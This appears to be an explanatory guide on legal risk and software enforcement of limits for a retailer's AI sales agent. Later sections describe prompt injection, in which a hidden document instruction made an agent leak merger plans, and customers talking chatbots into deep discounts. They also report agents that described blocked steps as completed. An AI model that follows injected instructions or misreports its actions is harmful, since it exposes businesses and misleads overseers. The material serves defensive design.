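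It would matter if the customer used her own AI agent to haggle. Suppose she tells it in the morning to find a cheap fridge, and by lunchtime it has agreed on 80% off. If a court followed *Quoine*, the retailer could not rely on anything she realised after the deal was made, and she had no particular mistake in mind when she instructed the agent. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting terms that businesses could adopt before trading with each other, but the European Law Institute has not approved them. Until such terms are common, a price floor enforced by the retailer's own software is much safer than a defence based on what someone knew.

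### Was the 80% discount binding?

The small British shop whose chatbot offered 80% off never had to go to court. Its customer could have argued that the shop presented the chatbot as its representative and that he couldn't see its instructions. Hinojosa would hold businesses to promises like this because they choose the software and are best placed to prevent the harm. However, she considers this case more straightforward because of what the customer did.

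The shop could have replied that the two sides never agreed on that price. Its checkout rejected the code, so the customer's note in the order comments was at most a request for the discount, which the shop refused. But the shop also took a deposit, which can look like accepting the order. The shop could also have argued that nobody who spends an hour pushing a chatbot up to an 80% discount reasonably believes it has authority to agree, and that the customer knew the price was a mistake. His lawyer might answer, citing *Quoine*, that the shop had only made a wrong assumption about how its chatbot worked.

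The shop probably had the better case on these facts, mainly because of the rejected code and the hour of persuasion. Its case would have been much weaker if the customer had accepted the chatbot's earlier offer of 25% off, since many shops give discounts that large.

Two courts have rejected claims based on what a chatbot said. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) reports that a federal court in California rejected a claim against the publishing platform Substack on its facts, so other such claims could still succeed. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* reports a broader ruling by a Chinese court. A chatbot had told a user named Liang that it would pay him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. The answer was wrong, and he sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court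 held that AI can't make a legally recognised expression of intent, so the chatbot's output wasn't a binding offer.

A retailer shouldn't rely much on this first-instance ruling. Liang's chatbot gave information, whereas the retailer's agent sells goods in the retailer's name. If courts generally accepted that software can't express a business's intent, they would cast doubt on millions of ordinary online orders, a result that UNCITRAL and the American act set out to avoid.

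### Entries for sales to businesses

A promise to another business can be much more expensive than a discount. Suppose a landlord orders 40 washing machines at £500 each, one for each of 40 student flats. The retailer's standard terms limit compensation for late delivery to 5% of the price, which is £1,000 for this order. The landlord writes, "We need these by 1 September and can't accept your limit on compensation," and the retailer's AI agent answers, "No problem, that's all confirmed." The machines arrive two weeks late, and the landlord loses £200 a week in rent on each flat. The retailer could face a £16,000 claim on a £20,000 order.

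A payment limit wouldn't have stopped this, because the agent didn't pay anything. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) concludes from the BMW case that a system may answer routine questions, but shouldn't make a binding purchase offer, approve credit, alter a contract or commit the dealer's money without defined controls and human approval. The retailer can turn this into entries for particular terms.

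| Term | What the agent may do | What it may not do alone | Class of the restricted act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability caps | Send the published clause | Raise, remove or reinterpret a cap | Reserved |
| Delivery dates | Give the courier's estimate and call it an estimate | Guarantee a date or agree to a penalty for lateness | Reserved |
| Exclusivity | Record the request | Promise to supply only one buyer in an area, or to buy from only one supplier | Reserved |
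| Renewals | Remind the buyer when a contract ends | Renew, extend or cancel it, or hold a price for the next term | Reserved |
| The buyer's own terms | Acknowledge that an order has arrived | Accept an order that refers to the buyer's terms | Reserved |
| Settlement of disputes | Collect documents and pass on proposals | Make or accept an offer to settle | Reserved |
| Admissions of fault | Apologise and record what happened | State who caused an injury, damage or a breach of contract | Prohibited |

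A routine-looking renewal can commit the retailer for years in a single message. If the agent renews a maintenance contract for 200 appliances at £60 each a year for three years, the retailer must provide £36,000 of work. If repairs now cost £15 more per appliance each year than when the last contract was signed, renewing at the old price costs the retailer £9,000 over the three years. Exclusivity is harder to value because the loss is the sales the retailer would have made to other customers, and it can also raise questions of competition law.

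The row on the buyer's own terms covers accepting them by accident, as many human sales staff have done. A purchase order often states in small print that the buyer's terms apply, and a seller who replies "order accepted" may have agreed to them. The agent can safely write, "We have received your order and will reply once someone has checked it."

Settlements are reserved because they usually end both sides' claims for good. An agent that offers the landlord £5,000 "to close this" may also give up the retailer's claim for an unpaid invoice. Admissions of fault are prohibited because a person can make one in their own name, after speaking to the insurer. Liability policies commonly forbid the business to admit liability without the insurer's consent. The entry on admissions must also stop the agent from denying fault, since a false denial can mislead the customer. It must still allow ordinary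 refunds, such as for a broken kettle, and it should allow apologies. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

The agent can break most of these rules in a short, friendly reply, so the list should cover agreeing to terms as well as drafting them: "The agent may not state, change, waive or agree to a contract term in its own words. It may send approved clauses. It passes any other request to the sales manager and tells the buyer that nothing changes until the manager confirms it in writing."

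Barnes Law warns suppliers of AI services against absolute warranties, such as a promise that a system will be error-free. It also recommends logging what a system received and produced, which version was running, and whether an employee reviewed the output. This advice applies to the retailer too. Such logs can help or hurt the retailer, and so can its never list. A list that the retailer tests and enforces is evidence of reasonable care. But if the list forbids the agent to describe guarantees and the retailer let it do so for months, a customer's lawyer can use the list against the retailer.

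### Three protections and their limits

A business can tell customers about the agent's limits, make its quotes depend on confirmation, or allow only fixed wording for terms.

**A notice to customers** works best when it is specific. A general warning such as "This assistant can make mistakes" doesn't show customers which answers to doubt. A notice such as "This assistant cannot change prices, guarantees or contract terms" makes it harder for a customer to claim that she believed it could, which weakens an argument from apparent authority. Business Law Today advises companies to warn consumers of their tools' limitations, whereas Hinojosa argues that standard disclaimers shouldn't defeat a customer's reliance on an official channel. A notice is also less useful against a wrong statement of fact. If the agent says that the guarantee already covers five years, it is describing the guarantee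 rather than changing it, so the notice doesn't contradict the statement. English law also restricts the exclusion of liability, and a retailer can't remove its duties under consumer law with a notice.

**If quotes are valid only once confirmed**, the agent has made no offer that the landlord can accept until the sales manager confirms his terms. If the retailer sends 40 business quotes a day and each takes three minutes to check, she spends two hours a day checking them. For ordinary shoppers, the checkout page can serve as the confirmation, as long as its prices come from the pricing software, not the agent.

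The condition has to be in the quote itself. Afik Law (2026) reports a case in which a telecoms company's salesperson agreed terms with a consumer by text message, and the company then emailed a summary that added charges. The consumer didn't reply. The court held that the text messages were a binding contract, which the company couldn't change by relying on the consumer's silence. A retailer that sends its conditions after the agent has written "agreed" could lose in the same way. If the retailer's staff regularly honoured unconfirmed quotes, that would also undermine the condition, because customers would have good reason to expect them to be honoured.

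Confirmation doesn't prevent misrepresentation either. Air Canada sold Moffatt both tickets through its normal booking process at the correct full price. The false statement was about what would happen afterwards, so a price check would not have caught it.

**Fixed wording** deals with that problem, because the agent sends an approved paragraph about guarantees instead of writing its own. Someone has to keep the paragraphs up to date, and the website and the agent should draw on the same copy, or the retailer will have two versions of its policy, as Air Canada did. The agent can still choose the wrong paragraph, or add an unapproved claim to the right one, such as "so you're covered for five years". Even accurate wording can mislead a customer. If her freezer fails in its fourth month, she may read a correct paragraph about the manufacturer's guarantee and conclude that the retailer owes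 her nothing.

| Protection | What it does well | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific notice | Makes it harder to believe the agent had authority | False statements of fact; duties under consumer law |
| Confirmation | Prevents the agent from completing a contract | False statements that lead to a purchase at the correct price |
| Fixed wording | Keeps statements about terms accurate | The wrong paragraph, added comments, questions nobody foresaw |

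The retailer needs fixed wording most, because it is the only one of the three measures that makes a false statement less likely. Confirmation is worth the delay for business sales, where one sentence can cost £16,000. The retailer might as well have a notice too, since it costs almost nothing, but shouldn't relax any other limit because of it.

When a wrong promise reaches a customer, a person should decide whether to honour it. The agent may not withdraw the promise or insist on it, since withdrawing it can amount to refusing a valid claim. The sales manager needs to see the conversation quickly, because the retailer can withdraw an offer freely only until the customer accepts it. She should also find out how many other customers received the same promise. Honouring a £60 mistake for one customer is usually cheaper than arguing about it, but honouring 400 would cost £24,000, so the finance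 director should decide.

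## Customers in vulnerable circumstances

Most entries on the retailer's list depend on facts that software can check, such as the size of a refund or the date of a delivery. Many businesses would also want a rule that the agent may never decide alone for a vulnerable customer. The rule is meant to help people such as a recent widow, who may not have the energy to argue with a chatbot about a freezer. But the agent can follow it only if it can identify vulnerable customers, and often nobody has given it that information.

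### Almost half of all adults

The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. It names four drivers of vulnerability:

- **Health:** conditions or illnesses that affect a person's ability to carry out day-to-day tasks.
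- **Life events:** bereavement, job loss, the end of a relationship and similar events.
- **Resilience:** a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks.
- **Capability:** little knowledge of money or confidence in managing it, or poor skills in areas such as reading or using the internet.

The guidance is for financial firms, but the four drivers are just as useful for thinking about refunds.

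The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) found that 49% of UK adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic linked to these drivers. Low resilience was the most common (26%), followed by a negative life event in the past year (20%), low capability (17%) and poor health (9%). The share was 73% in households with an income below £15,000 but still 37% in those with £50,000 or more, so income is a poor guide to who is affected. The true figure may be higher, because the survey has no questions about some sensitive matters, such as domestic abuse, and probably includes too few people who don't use the internet.

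If the retailer's customers are like the rest of the population, the proposed rule would send 294 of the 600 daily refund requests to a person. At four minutes each, that is nearly 20 hours of work a day. Many of these customers would gain nothing from the review, and some would be worse off. A man whose father died eight months ago may need no help to return a toaster, but the rule would make him wait for a refund that other customers get in seconds.

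The FCA regards vulnerability as a spectrum of risk and doesn't assume that everyone with one of these characteristics is vulnerable. A business that writes such a rule probably has in mind only people in acute difficulty, whom a wrong decision now could seriously harm, but it still has to identify them.

### What customers don't say

Only 42% of people in vulnerable circumstances said they had told the firms they deal with about their situation, according to research for the FCA reported in *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms to get the right support* (2025). Reasons for not telling firms included embarrassment (37%), not wanting to be treated differently (24%), fear of a worse deal (23%) and not knowing that the firm would help (19%). Of those who had told a firm, 58% said it acted to give them the support they needed.

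These figures cover banks, insurers and other financial firms. People presumably tell an appliance shop even less, because few would expect it to care.

The information customers do disclose also goes out of date. One adult in five had a negative life event within the past year, and many of them will have found a new job or recovered from an illness by the next. Meanwhile, a customer who was fine in March may be ill by June.

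### A detector's mistakes

Some businesses would try to fill this gap with a model that detects signs of difficulty in messages and payment records. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 credit customers, of whom 1,000 are in acute difficulty. The model finds 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 1,600 people, 700 correctly and 900 wrongly, and misses 300. As with the retailer's fraud score, more than half of the flags are false alarms.

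The detector's value depends on what happens to the people it flags. If a clerk spends four minutes reading each flagged account, at the earlier figure of £4 a review, the 900 false alarms cost £3,600. That is cheap if some of the 700 would otherwise have received a debt collection letter in the week of a funeral. If the retailer refuses credit to everyone the detector flags, 900 people lose a loan because of a wrong guess about their private lives.

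The retailer treats the 300 missed customers like any others, so one of them might agree by chat to repayments she can meet only by skipping meals. She is unlikely to complain, and the retailer's records will show a successful repayment plan.

The retailer could make the detector more sensitive, so that it finds, say, 90% of the people in difficulty but wrongly flags 30% of the others. The last column below gives the cost of each additional person found, compared with the row above. It optimistically assumes that the clerks never overlook anyone.

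| Who gets a review | Reviews | False alarms | Missed | Cost per additional person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers flagged at the first setting | 1,600 | 900 | 300 | £9 |
| Customers flagged at the looser setting | 3,600 | 2,700 | 100 | £40 |
| All customers | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0 | £256 |

Paying £40 to find someone in acute difficulty seems reasonable if it prevents serious harm. If it costs £256, the retailer might do more good by spending the money on extra phone staff.

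All of these rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. To test a detector, the retailer needs to know which customers were in difficulty, and it mostly knows this about those who told it. A detector that finds 70% of those customers may find far fewer of the people who said nothing, who are the ones it is supposed to help. Kisby expects AI to spot warning signs, but thinks that judging vulnerability still takes a person who listens and asks questions.

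### Reserving by status

The rule can take three forms, depending on what triggers the handover to a person. The most obvious trigger is a flag on the customer's account. Once an account is flagged, a person makes every decision about that customer.

A record like this saves people from explaining a painful situation each time they get in touch. The FCA wants firms to have systems that note a customer's needs and retrieve them later. For example, a clerk who can see that a customer is nearly blind will know not to email her a photo of the return label.

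The record can also do harm. If the retailer's scoring model can read the flag, it may start to turn flagged customers down because they repay less often, and the 23% who feared a worse deal would have been right. Critical Research's *Vulnerability review* (2024), a study for the FCA, found that people in vulnerable circumstances were more likely than others to say a provider had turned them down for a product they thought suitable. The finding doesn't show that flags caused the refusals, since many of these people also had less money, but it is a reason to keep the flag away from any software that approves, prices or refuses. If a customer has lost her job, the affordability check will pick up her lower income without the flag.

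Data protection law is another obstacle. Health information has special protection in Britain, so a business needs a specific legal ground to record it, such as the customer's explicit consent. A detector's guess that a customer is depressed may well count as health information, and she can't have consented to its being recorded if she doesn't know about it. A credit decision that uses the flag could also fall under the tighter limits that Britain kept for automated decisions based on such data.

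The retailer can avoid much of this by recording what the customer needs instead of her condition. "Phone before sending any letter about money; ask again in December" is more useful to a clerk than "bipolar disorder", and much less damaging if it leaks. The customer should have agreed to the note and be able to have it removed. The FCA also advises firms not to call customers "vulnerable" when dealing with them, because many dislike the label, so the agent shouldn't tell customers that it has marked them as vulnerable.

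### Reserving by trigger

A trigger brings in a member of staff when something happens in the conversation or on the account, whoever the customer is. It relies on what the customer says today, so it can't be out of date, and the retailer doesn't need a permanent record of the customer's health.

| Trigger | What the agent does at once | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports a customer's death | Stops payment reminders and marketing | What happens to the balance and open orders |
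| A customer says she can't pay, or two payments fail | Offers the one short pause it may grant | Any longer arrangement |
| A customer mentions serious debts elsewhere | Gives the contact details of a free debt adviser | Whether to hold off collection, and for how long |
| A message mentions suicide or self-harm | Gives emergency and crisis line numbers and alerts a trained colleague | Everything else |

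In the last row, the agent must not judge whether the customer is serious, and the message can't wait in the ordinary queue, so a retailer that runs its agent overnight needs someone on call. The retailer should also look after the staff who take these conversations, as the FCA says firms should.

Triggers based on words can wrongly flag "my kettle has died" and miss "it's just me now", which may mean a bereavement. The retailer should set them broadly, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. If 5% of the 600 daily messages set one off by mistake, a clerk spends two hours a day checking those 30 messages. Triggers based on events, such as two failed payments, are more dependable because the customer doesn't have to say anything. But they miss a customer who always pays the retailer first and the electricity company last.

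A trigger for human review should delay only decisions against the customer. If a widow asks for a refund on her husband's unopened shaver, the AI agent should pay it at once and then pass her message to a person.

### Reserving by decision

In the third form, the business picks the decisions that do the most harm to someone in difficulty, and a person makes those decisions for every customer, regardless of who she is or what she says. An energy supplier would pick disconnection, and a hire-purchase lender would pick repossession. The retailer's closest equivalents are starting debt collection and cutting a credit limit, which its register already reserves for a person.

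Suppose 300 of the 10,000 credit customers fall far enough behind in a month for the retailer to consider collection, and 150 of them are in acute difficulty. The detector would find 105 of the 150 and miss 45. If a person handles all 300 cases at 20 minutes each, that takes 100 hours, and none of the 45 gets an automatic collection letter. Having a person make every decision about the 1,600 customers the detector flags would take about 213 hours, assuming two decisions per customer at four minutes each. By reviewing all the collection cases instead, the retailer can protect more people from the worst outcome in less than half the time, without collecting any health data.

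As with credit refusals, the person deciding needs information the software lacks. An unpaid balance of £340 doesn't show whether the customer is careless or in hospital, so the entry has to require contact: "Nobody may start collection until a member of staff has spoken to the customer, or has tried on three different days and in two different ways." The second way is needed because some customers can't use a phone.

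Reserving by decision also leaves out any decision the business didn't think to list. A customer with failing eyesight might miss a message about a new payment date and be charged a £12 late fee, and a business that lists repossession is unlikely to list a fee that small. Triggers catch some of these cases, and notes of customers' needs catch others. The retailer should therefore reserve its most harmful decisions whoever the customer is, add triggers, and keep notes only for customers who want them. It can start without the detector. If it adds one later, a flag should only prompt an offer of help.

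### Getting through to a person

Any rule the retailer writes will miss some vulnerable customers, who will then have to ask for a human adviser themselves. Financial Reporter's *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers* cites research by ArvatoConnect, a company that runs customer service for other businesses. Among the financially vulnerable customers in that research, only 23% reached a human adviser easily, 35% reached one after significant effort, and 15% didn't reach one at all. About a quarter gave up trying to get help altogether.

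If those rates held for the 300 customers the detector missed, 45 of them would never reach a person and another 105 would do so only with "significant effort". But the figures deserve caution because ArvatoConnect has an interest in the problem it describes, and the article explains how the company surveyed firms but not how many customers it asked or how it chose them. "Significant effort" also includes long waits, which were common on telephone helplines well before AI.

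The firms' answers may be more informative, because the 1,000 senior managers who gave them had little reason to make their employers look bad. Only 29% said their firms build routes to human support into their AI systems, and 27% said they test those systems on scenarios involving vulnerable customers.

Critical Research's study is independent of anyone selling customer service. In March and April 2024 the researchers surveyed 1,500 people, some of them face to face because they weren't online, and then interviewed 20 financial services customers in depth. Every good experience in the study involved help that felt personal and fitted the customer's needs, such as regular calls from the same bank employee, while the bad ones involved standardised handling. In related figures from the FCA, 44% of people in vulnerable circumstances reported a negative experience with a financial firm, compared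 with 33% of other customers.

This evidence supports giving people a way around the standard process, but it doesn't show that a human always does better than software. The researchers found that customers could get tailored help through any channel, and a clerk who reads from a script is as standardised as a chatbot. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common tailored or standardised treatment is, and people who felt well treated may remember the help as more personal than it was.

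The retailer can measure how reliably customers reach a person by having staff pose as customers. If all 50 test customers in a month reach a person within ten minutes, the true failure rate is probably below 6%. Some of the tests should use short, confused or badly spelled messages, since a fluent employee who knows what to ask for will get through more easily than many real customers.

### A college that removed its safeguards

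A business can get into legal trouble for dropping a human check, even if nobody there wanted customers harmed. The leading case, *Productivity Partners v ACCC*, is Australian and does not involve AI. Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, an online vocational school. The government paid students' fees directly to the college, and each student then owed the government the fees plus 20%. The debt arose immediately after a cut-off called the census date, according to the High Court of Australia's summary of the ruling, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024).

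The college paid recruiters a commission for each student. It knew that some recruiters signed up people who didn't understand the debt they were taking on or couldn't read well enough for the course. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd* (2025) describes two safeguards. Staff phoned new students, usually about 48 hours after they enrolled, to check that they understood the debt and could do the course. The college also withdrew students before the census date if it couldn't contact them or they weren't taking part. Sladen Legal's *Senior Management liability for the conduct of a company business* (2024) reports that about half of the students had been leaving before the first census date, by choice or automatically.

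The recruiters disliked these checks and began sending students to other colleges. As enrolments fell, the college stopped phoning students in September 2015 and let the recruiters make the calls. It also stopped withdrawing people who weren't taking part. About 5,500 people were left with debts totalling over A$60 million, roughly A$11,000 each, and around 86% of them never logged in to their course, according to the ACCC's *Captain Cook College, Site Group and Blake Wills to pay total penalties*. The government later waived the debts.

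In August 2024 the High Court upheld the finding that this was unconscionable conduct, which Australian consumer law forbids. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* notes that the court reached this result without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer. The following year the Federal Court imposed penalties of A$20 million on the college for this conduct and A$10 million on its parent company, though both were already in administration. Blake Wills, the parent's chief operating officer, had known the essential facts and taken part. He received a penalty of A$400,000 and a three-year ban from managing companies.

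Mondaq's *When Systems Decide*, a legal commentary, applies the ruling to AI. It argues that a pricing, eligibility or collections model could be unconscionable if it foreseeably produces harsh results for vulnerable groups, particularly when there is no effective way to escalate a case, override the model or get human review. That goes further than the court did. The college knew about the risk, had regularly seen it materialise, removed the checks to increase its revenue, and kept the fees. A business that adopts a flawed AI system in good faith is in a different position, at least until it learns about the flaw.

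The ruling doesn't bind British courts, but the retailer could easily repeat the college's mistake. Suppose its collections manager complains that phoning customers before starting collection slows repayments, and asks to let the agent send a text instead. The retailer wrote in its own register that the call is there to find people in acute difficulty. If it drops the call just to collect money faster, that entry becomes evidence that it knew the risk. The change would be much easier to defend if the retailer had first used both methods for a month and found that the texts identified as many people in difficulty as the calls did.

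## Writing limits that the software enforces

An entry on the never list has no effect until someone builds it into the system. The quickest way is to add "Never refund more than £133" to the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the language model receives with every conversation. The slower way is to have a separate program check each refund before any money moves. Editing the prompt takes a minute, so a busy team may well never build the separate check.

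### An instruction in the prompt or a check outside the model

The model receives both the business's instructions and the customer's messages as text. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that language models don't reliably distinguish commands from data, so a customer's message or an uploaded document can override the business's instructions. But the model can only pay someone by writing a tool call that other software carries out, and AWS recommends putting a check between the model and that software.

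AWS sells a policy engine that does this, and researchers elsewhere have tested the idea. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini summarise a document that contained a hidden instruction to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a rule against leaks in its prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. When an outside program called FORGE checked every action, the plans did not leak in any of 15 trials, five for each of three rule configurations. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, old model, and a newer one might have resisted the hidden instruction. But the retailer would have to test that again for every new model, whereas the outside check works the same way whichever model the retailer uses.

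The retailer should also keep the limit in the prompt, because without it the agent will promise a £200 refund and then fail to pay it.

The check can go in the payment system's own code or in a policy engine that covers all the agent's tools. AWS warns that checks scattered across many tools become hard to audit, though this matters less to a retailer with only a few. A limit in the payment system applies even to calls that bypass the policy engine, such as those made through a second connection that an engineer later gives the agent, perhaps to fix an urgent fault. The refund limit is important enough to set in both places.

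### One refund, step by step

Say a customer returns a £90 microwave and asks for her money back.

1. The model writes a tool call to refund £90 on her order.
2. A gateway, the program between the agent and its tools, holds the call.
3. The gateway adds facts that the model didn't write. It takes the customer's identity from her login, and the price, delivery date and payment card from the order records.
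4. The policy engine compares the call and these facts with its rules.
5. The gateway either forwards the call to the payment system or blocks it and tells the agent why.

AWS's engine uses rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. Each rule either permits or forbids certain calls, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how the engine combines them. The engine blocks everything by default, so a call needs at least one permit rule that matches it. A single matching forbid rule blocks the call, however many permits it has. For a call $r$,

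$$\text{allow}(r) \iff (\text{some permit matches } r) \text{ and } (\text{no forbid matches } r).$$

The order of the rules doesn't matter. Suppose the retailer starts with two rules, one permitting refunds of up to £133 and one forbidding refunds to any account other than the one used to pay.

| Call | Does a permit match? | Does a forbid match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund £90 to the original card | Yes | No | Allowed |
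| Refund £90 to a new bank account | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Refund £200 to the original card | No | No | Blocked by default |
| Delete a photo attached to a claim | No | No | Blocked by default |

The engine blocks the deletion even though nobody wrote a rule about photos. Default deny therefore suits a never list, which can't name every action in advance. AWS's gateway also hides from the agent any tool that the rules would always block.

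Exceptions are easy to get wrong because, in Cedar, an exception to a forbid rule only lifts the ban and doesn't grant permission. If an employee writes "forbid refunds over £133 unless the refunds manager has approved them", an approved £200 refund still won't go through. The retailer needs a second permit rule for approved refunds.

Cedar also has no "refer this to a person" result. The engine blocks both the £200 refund, which is for the refunds manager to decide, and the deletion of the photo, which is prohibited. The retailer has to build the distinction into the gateway. Whenever the engine blocks a call, the gateway could send a second query to check whether the rules permit referring that kind of case to a person and, if so, put the case in the manager's queue. If the gateway leaves the referral to the agent and the agent fails to make it, the customer gets neither a refund nor a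 refusal.

The software needs to tell the agent immediately when it blocks an action. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, ran simulated purchasing projects in which a gate blocked any step that the agent tried to take out of turn. When one of the smaller models was told of the block only with the next message, its replies presented 70 of the 86 blocked steps as completed. When it was told immediately, its replies presented none of the 89 blocked steps that way. A customer who is told that a blocked refund is on its way may wait a week before asking again.

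### Facts the model can't change

One of AWS's example rules permits a bulk discount, except on certain products, if the customer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a digitally signed login record, so the model can't invent it, but the quantity and the products come from the model's tool call. AWS writes that the engine rejects unexpected values, and it would refuse the discount for a quantity of 49. But if a platinum customer buying five kettles persuades the model to enter 50, the engine permits the discount, and only a second check at the checkout would catch the false quantity.

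The same problem affects refunds. If the model supplies the price, the delivery date and the condition of the item, the engine is only checking the refund against information from the model. A safer tool call contains just the order number. Software then confirms that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, looks up the other facts and calculates the refund. For a partial refund, such as £25 for a dented door, the amount has to come from the conversation, so the software should at least cap it at what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds.

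Records can be wrong too. In the simulated projects, an agent behind the gate completed 98% of projects without a mistake when the records were accurate. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the records, the success rate fell to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, and to 41% with about two. If the warehouse forgets to scan a returned microwave, the retailer's engine will block the refund even if the customer explains, whereas a clerk might phone the warehouse. A missing or contradictory record should therefore send the case to a person.

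### Turning the list into code

Even a short rule can change when someone translates it into code. The introduction to Cedar in AWS's documentation uses the example of a tool that may only process refunds of "$500 or less". The sample code permits a refund only if `amount < 500`, so the engine would block a refund of exactly $500. The correct condition is `amount <= 500`.

This mistake does little damage. If a shop had a £500 limit and sold a £500 washing machine, every full refund on that machine would go to a person, and staff would soon ask why. But the mistake appears in a short example meant to teach the language, and a similar one can be expensive. Suppose the retailer's rule gives the £133 limit in pence, as 13,300, but the payment system counts in pounds. The agent could then refund up to £13,300. Testing the rule with refunds of £132.99, £133.00 and £133.01 would reveal both kinds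 of mistake.

Palumbo and colleagues check that each requirement in the written policy has at least one rule in the code, and that each rule follows from the requirement it is supposed to express. The first check finds requirements that nobody coded, and the second can find a `<` that should be `<=`. The retailer could do both checks with a two-column table and an employee who didn't write the code.

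A language model can also translate the written policy into rules, and AWS offers this as part of its service. Zhang and colleagues had a model turn an airline's policy into 16 rules, which gave the right answer in 32 of 33 test cases. The rules blocked none of the 49 correct changes in a set of reference solutions. But when the researchers had the model translate the same policy again, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49, mainly because they applied the restrictions on basic-economy tickets more strictly. The retailer should therefore have a person approve the translation, and shouldn't redo it every time someone edits the policy.

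### What formal analysis finds

Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier calls. This makes the language limited, but it also lets software convert the rules into mathematical formulas and prove things about them. A test tries some of the possible calls, while a proof covers all of them. AWS gives four examples of what its analysis can find:

- **A rule that never applies.** It permits a refund only if the customer's status is both gold and platinum. The author meant "or".
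- **A rule that always applies.** It permits a discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100.
- **Two rules that conflict.** One permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and the other forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second cancels out the first.
- **A change that loosens a rule by accident.** The old rule allowed no bulk discount on limited-edition products. An editor adds "and the quantity is over 200" to the exception, which looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

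The last kind of check may be the most useful to a business that edits its rules often. The software compares the old rules with the new ones and labels each action, for example as "equivalent" or "more permissive". The finance director can then ask about anything marked "more permissive" without reading the code.

Formal analysis can find contradictions between rules, but it can't show whether a rule expresses what the business meant. The $500 rule is consistent, so it would pass. A rule that gives customers 30 days from delivery to reject a faulty cooker would also pass. If the retailer agreed to install the cooker, the law counts the 30 days from installation, but the software can't detect the conflict unless someone has entered that law.

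### Running totals and earlier events

Cedar keeps no record of earlier refunds, so it checks each of four £125 refunds on one fridge separately and allows them all. To enforce the retailer's cap of £133 per customer in 90 days, a second program must keep a total of each customer's refunds over that period. The gateway adds this total to the facts for each call, and the rule permits a refund only if the total plus the new amount is no more than £133.

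If a customer opens two chat windows and asks for £125 in each at the same moment, both checks may run while the total is still zero, and the retailer pays £250. The program should add the £125 to the total before it allows the payment, and subtract it if the payment fails.

FORGE was designed for rules that depend on earlier events. It records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action goes ahead, FORGE follows these links backwards and applies its rules to what it finds. The retailer could use FORGE to permit a £200 refund only if the history contains an approval from the refunds manager's own account. A customer's message saying "your manager already approved this" would not satisfy the rule.

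In one test by Palumbo and colleagues, a group of agents had to get approval before looking up drug labels. The agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 trials when the rule was only in their prompts, and none with FORGE. Each approval covered only one agent session. The retailer should make its approvals narrower by naming the order and the amount. Otherwise, an approval for £200 could be used to release £2,000.

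Rules that depend on earlier events also have weaknesses. FORGE's airline rules require the customer to confirm a booking change, but any earlier confirmation in the conversation counts, even one for a different reservation. The language has no built-in way to represent time, so someone would have to program the 90-day period separately. Analysis of these more powerful rules can also be incomplete. For a refund desk, simple rules plus a reliable running total are probably the better choice.

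### Facts held in another system

A request can look fine when the fact that makes it wrong is recorded somewhere else. Suppose a customer returns a £90 vacuum cleaner and, while she waits for the refund, asks her bank to reverse the card payment. The bank returns her money, but only finance's records show this. Two days later the agent finds a valid order and a warehouse scan of the return, and refunds her again.

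*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) introduces PhantomPolicy, a set of tests of whether AI assistants break company rules when they can't see the information needed to follow them. In one test, an employee asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", is for personnel staff and managers only, but nothing the assistant can see shows this. The set contains 60 requests that break a company rule and 60 that don't. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each carried out between 54 and 59 of the 60 forbidden requests.

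The researchers deliberately removed every clue to the rules, so no model could have known them, which makes this result less alarming. Their comparison of two outside checkers is more useful. One looked only at the content of each action and judged 68.8% of cases correctly. The other, Sentinel, had access to the company's records about people and documents. It applied each proposed action to a copy of those records, checked whether the result broke any of seven rules, and allowed the action, blocked it or asked for clarification. It was right in 93.0% of cases.

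Wu and Gong wrote both the tests and the records that Sentinel used, so the records contained what Sentinel needed. A real company's records have gaps. The tests also cover emails and shared documents, not refunds. The retailer can still apply a lesson from them by writing down, for each rule, which system holds the fact that decides it, and checking that the gateway can read that system. A rule against paying twice won't work if the gateway can't read the bank's records of reversals.

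### Steps in a conversation

Some rules require the agent to do something before it acts, such as read out the total and wait for the customer to say yes. Checking the amount doesn't show whether the customer agreed to it.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) estimate in *POLICYGUARD* that about two-thirds of the requirements in one airline policy are of this kind. The policy comes from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. In their system, PolicyGuard, a second language model reads the whole conversation before the agent changes anything and compares it with the policy and a checklist. It then allows the change or tells the agent which step is missing.

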